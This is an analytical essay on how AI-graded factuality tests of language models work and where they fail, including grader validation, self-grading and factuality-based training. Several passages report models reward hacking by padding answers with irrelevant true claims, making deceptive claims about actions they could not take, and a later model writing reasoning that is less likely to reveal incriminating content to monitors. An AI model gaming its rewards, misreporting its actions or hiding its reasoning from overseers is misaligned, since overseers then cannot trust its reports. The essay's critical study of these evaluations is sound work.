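OpenAI used its grader for ChatGPT-style prompts to compare gpt-5-thinking with o3. It found that gpt-5-thinking's rate of incorrect claims was 65% lower and that 78% fewer of its responses contained a major error.

OpenAI's grader agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims and, on manual inspection of the disagreements, seemed to catch more errors than they did. Wei and colleagues made the same kind of argument for SAFE, but they reported that it won 76 of 100 cases and lost 19, whereas OpenAI reports only a tendency without a count.

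The card also leaves out:

- how many claims people judged, and from which models' answers
- who those people were, and what sources and time they had
- who inspected the disagreements, and how many they looked at
- whether the inspectors knew which verdict was the grader's
- how often the grader had flagged a claim that was true

By itself, 75% is a reasonable figure. Two of the researchers on the reproduction study by Amatya and colleagues labelled the same 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels, and they agreed on only 78%.

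It does, however, suggest that the validation material was very different from LongFact. If there are only two labels, every disagreement is a claim that either the grader or the people flagged as an error and the other passed. The shares flagged by each must therefore add up to at least 25%. If the grader flagged at least as many claims as the people did, as the inspection suggests, it flagged at least one in eight. On LongFact, o3 flagged about one in a hundred of gpt-5-thinking's claims. Even a thorough validation on such different material wouldn't show how many errors a grader misses on LongFact.

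### What a rate near 1% can mean

A measured error rate mixes real errors that the grader caught with correct claims that it wrongly flagged:

**measured rate = (true error rate × share of errors caught) + (share of claims that are correct × share of those wrongly flagged)**

A measured rate of 0.7% means the grader can't be wrongly flagging much more than 0.7% of correct claims, because those false alarms alone would push the rate higher. But it doesn't limit how many errors the grader could be missing. The table assumes no false alarms and an answer of 100 claims.

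| Share of errors caught | True error rate | Chance of at least one error in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 50% |
| Half | 1.4% | 76% |
| A quarter | 2.8% | 94% |
| A tenth | 7.0% | Over 99% |

The last column also assumes that errors are spread evenly. They probably cluster in answers about obscure subjects, so fewer answers would contain one. Even so, a reader of a long answer should expect an error more often than "0.7%" suggests.

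False alarms raise the measured error rate. If the grader catches half of the errors and flags 0.5% of correct claims, a measured error rate of 0.7% corresponds to a true rate of 0.4%.

The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either error rate. If the grader catches the same share of both models' errors and flags few correct claims as wrong, o3's true error rate on the concept questions is still about six times that of gpt-5-thinking. But a better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot. If the grader catches 80% of o3's errors and 40% of gpt-5-thinking's, the true rates would be 5.6% and 1.75%, a ratio of about three.

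Audits of other raters can't supply the missing figure, the share of errors that o3 catches. Amatya and colleagues found that, where their two annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. VeriScore therefore errs mostly by rejecting too much, and its precision scores are probably too low. But it fails claims when evidence is missing, whereas o3 can answer "unsure", so o3 may well err by accepting too much. The audit also used roughly equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so its percentages don't apply to a set where 99% pass. OpenAI could measure the share directly by planting false claims in answers, as Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues did with research reports, and counting how many o3 finds.

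### Grading itself and its successor

In this test o3 graded both its own answers and those of its replacement, gpt-5-thinking. o3 may make a false claim in an answer and then accept the same claim as a grader. Browsing only partly protects against this, because o3 can rely on the same misleading page both times. Missing its own errors in this way would make o3's score too good, and the true gap between it and gpt-5-thinking would be wider than reported.

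For gpt-5-thinking, the risk is instead that o3 will miss its errors. OpenAI built both models, so they may share some mistakes, which o3 would pass. As the older model, o3 may also miss subtle errors in a stronger model's work. OpenAI could have had another developer's model regrade a sample, but the card doesn't describe such a check. The choice of grader can matter a lot. When Amatya and colleagues had a second model regrade answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, up to a third of the labels changed.

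### Later reports

According to Aigazine, OpenAI was still using a web-connected grader for GPT-5.2, on prompts that resembled real conversations. The rate of incorrect claims was 1.1% for GPT-5's thinking model, 1.5% for GPT-5.1's and 0.8% for GPT-5.2's. Of the GPT-5.2 thinking model's responses, 5.8% contained a major error.

By April 2026 the emphasis had moved to known errors, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. The card's section on hallucinations gives no LongFact results and doesn't describe the grader or any comparison of the grader with human raters.

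Conversations that users flagged are closer to real harm than questions written by GPT-4, but testing on them favours the newer model, because they were selected for an earlier model's mistakes. A new model that makes just as many mistakes, but different ones, would look better. The same caution applies to a claim recorded in Claimer's *Public evidence library*, that GPT-5.5 Instant, a default ChatGPT model, made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor in flagged conversations.

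OpenAI has also begun to correct for length, though in a different test. HealthBench scores answers to health questions against a list of criteria, and longer answers tend to score higher. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI therefore deducts about three points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. OpenAI's published factuality results have no similar adjustment.

### Ratings as a training signal

When a developer trains a model on a rater's labels, the model can learn to exploit the rater's weaknesses. Huang and Chen's method, FactAlign, was an early example of such training. Their Wikipedia-based version of SAFE labelled single sentences as well as whole answers, and a sentence counted as desirable only if every fact in it passed. They repeated the cycle of labelling and training three times, each time with new questions and new answers from the partly trained model.

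In one control experiment, Huang and Chen trained the small model Gemma 2B only on general preference data, with no factuality labels. Its F1@100 rose from 61.7 to 68.9 while its precision fell from 77.4% to 69.9%, which shows that a higher F1@100 does not necessarily mean greater accuracy. They note that this kind of training usually makes answers longer, which would explain both changes.

The gains have been hard to repeat. Amatya and colleagues tested a model that Huang and Chen had released, and it scored 2.7 points above its starting point. When they repeated the training themselves, the score fell by 2.6 points, whereas Huang and Chen had reported a gain of 24.8. However, Amatya's team had left out the general preference data, and Huang and Chen's gain also disappears without it. They then trained one 8-billion-parameter model with each of five factuality methods, and none improved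 it substantially on a shared set of tests. They ran each method once, often with less training than the original, so larger runs might do better.

Chen and colleagues put a search-using rater directly into the training loop. The model writes an answer, a fast version of VeriScore checks it in under five seconds, and the training adjusts the model at once. With F supported claims out of T, the reward is:

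**reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J**

The first part is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. J is 1 if another language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two parts count. Chen and colleagues trained versions using different parts, then had GPT-4o compare their answers with the original model's.

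| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

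The version with the highest precision produced the answers GPT-4o preferred least. It had learned to add general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early experiment, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Adding the preference judge largely fixed this, as judged by GPT-4o. To reduce the risk that the model had merely learned to score well with one grader, Chen and colleagues used a weaker model as the judge in training and calculated the final scores with the original VeriScore. But the two versions of VeriScore use the same method, and nobody checked the final answers by hand, which they attribute to the $4 cost of human grading. They acknowledge that the model may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks.

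Amatya and colleagues found irrelevant but supported claims in 36% of the biographies from their own version of this model. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the model earns reward without doing what its trainers wanted. The reward did rise with the number of such claims, but 36% was the lowest figure among the methods that wrote long answers, and the highest was 46%. They had also given their version only a tenth of the original training.

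### Learning to say less

The models in Chen and colleagues' table didn't start giving short answers, partly because of the "+ 1" in the reward. An answer with only one claim, which is supported, scores 0.5 on the first part of the reward, while an answer with 50 claims, all supported, scores 0.98. Without such a correction, a model can most safely achieve high precision by giving short answers. Before the main training, Chen and colleagues trained their model on the most precise of ten answers to each question. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer.

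All-or-nothing rewards favor short answers more strongly. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the factual part of the reward is 1 if reference material supports every claim in the answer and 0 otherwise. Min and colleagues rejected the same strict rule for grading biographies. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of passing, an answer with one claim earns the reward 95% of the time, one with ten claims 60%, and one with 50 claims 8%. The method also scores how well an answer addresses the question, giving full marks to one that is sufficient and has no extra details. This discourages answers that are too short to be useful, but not brevity in general.

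*Only Say What You Know* compares its approach with a VeriScore reward like Chen and colleagues' and with a yes-or-no reward based on retrieved evidence, so both designs were still used as baselines in 2026.

Rewards for declining to answer have a similar effect. KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues tested, trains models on short questions and gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for an error. Guessing therefore earns more than declining, on average, only if the guess has a better than two-thirds chance of being right. The released model declined most SimpleQA questions. This partly explains the rise in its published score, which ignores declined questions. Whether this is an improvement depends on the user. A lawyer checking a citation may prefer no answer to a guess that is 60% likely to be right, but someone trying to remember the name of a film may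 prefer the guess.

### Factual error and dishonesty

A search-using rater compares a claim with evidence from the web, so its label doesn't show whether the model believed what it wrote. The model that named Tokyo as the latest Olympic host made an honest factual error, because its training text was out of date. Suppose instead that a model has only a vague idea when the botanist Ada Lindqvist was born, but states 1871 as a fact and happens to be right. The rater labels the claim supported, even though the model was dishonest about how much it knew.

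According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic defines honesty partly as asserting only what the model believes and expressing uncertainty when it has doubts. Anthropic tests for factual hallucinations separately from testing whether the model gives in to pressure or accepts a false premise. It is unclear from the summary whether Anthropic uses LongFact.

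OpenAI counts an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. To test GPT-5 for this, OpenAI set tasks that the model couldn't complete. When it removed the images from questions about images, o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. When it disabled the browsing tools, the rates were 61% and 11%. A search-using rater would help little in these tests, because no web page shows whether a model looked at an image or ran a search.

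OpenAI also had a monitor read the models' written reasoning in conversations representative of ordinary use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. OpenAI reported that, on a test set, 81% of the responses the monitor flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones. OpenAI did not publish equivalent figures for its factuality graders.

This method depends on models writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. That could make it harder to tell whether a false claim was a mistake.

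Training on a rater's labels can also lead a model to say things that contradict what it has learned. A model that has learned that Gerhard Fischer only brought the metal detector to market may still earn more reward for calling him an inventor, because a rater can easily confirm that claim. The same training can also make a model more honest, by teaching it to leave out a birth year it would only be guessing. The factuality score could rise in both cases.
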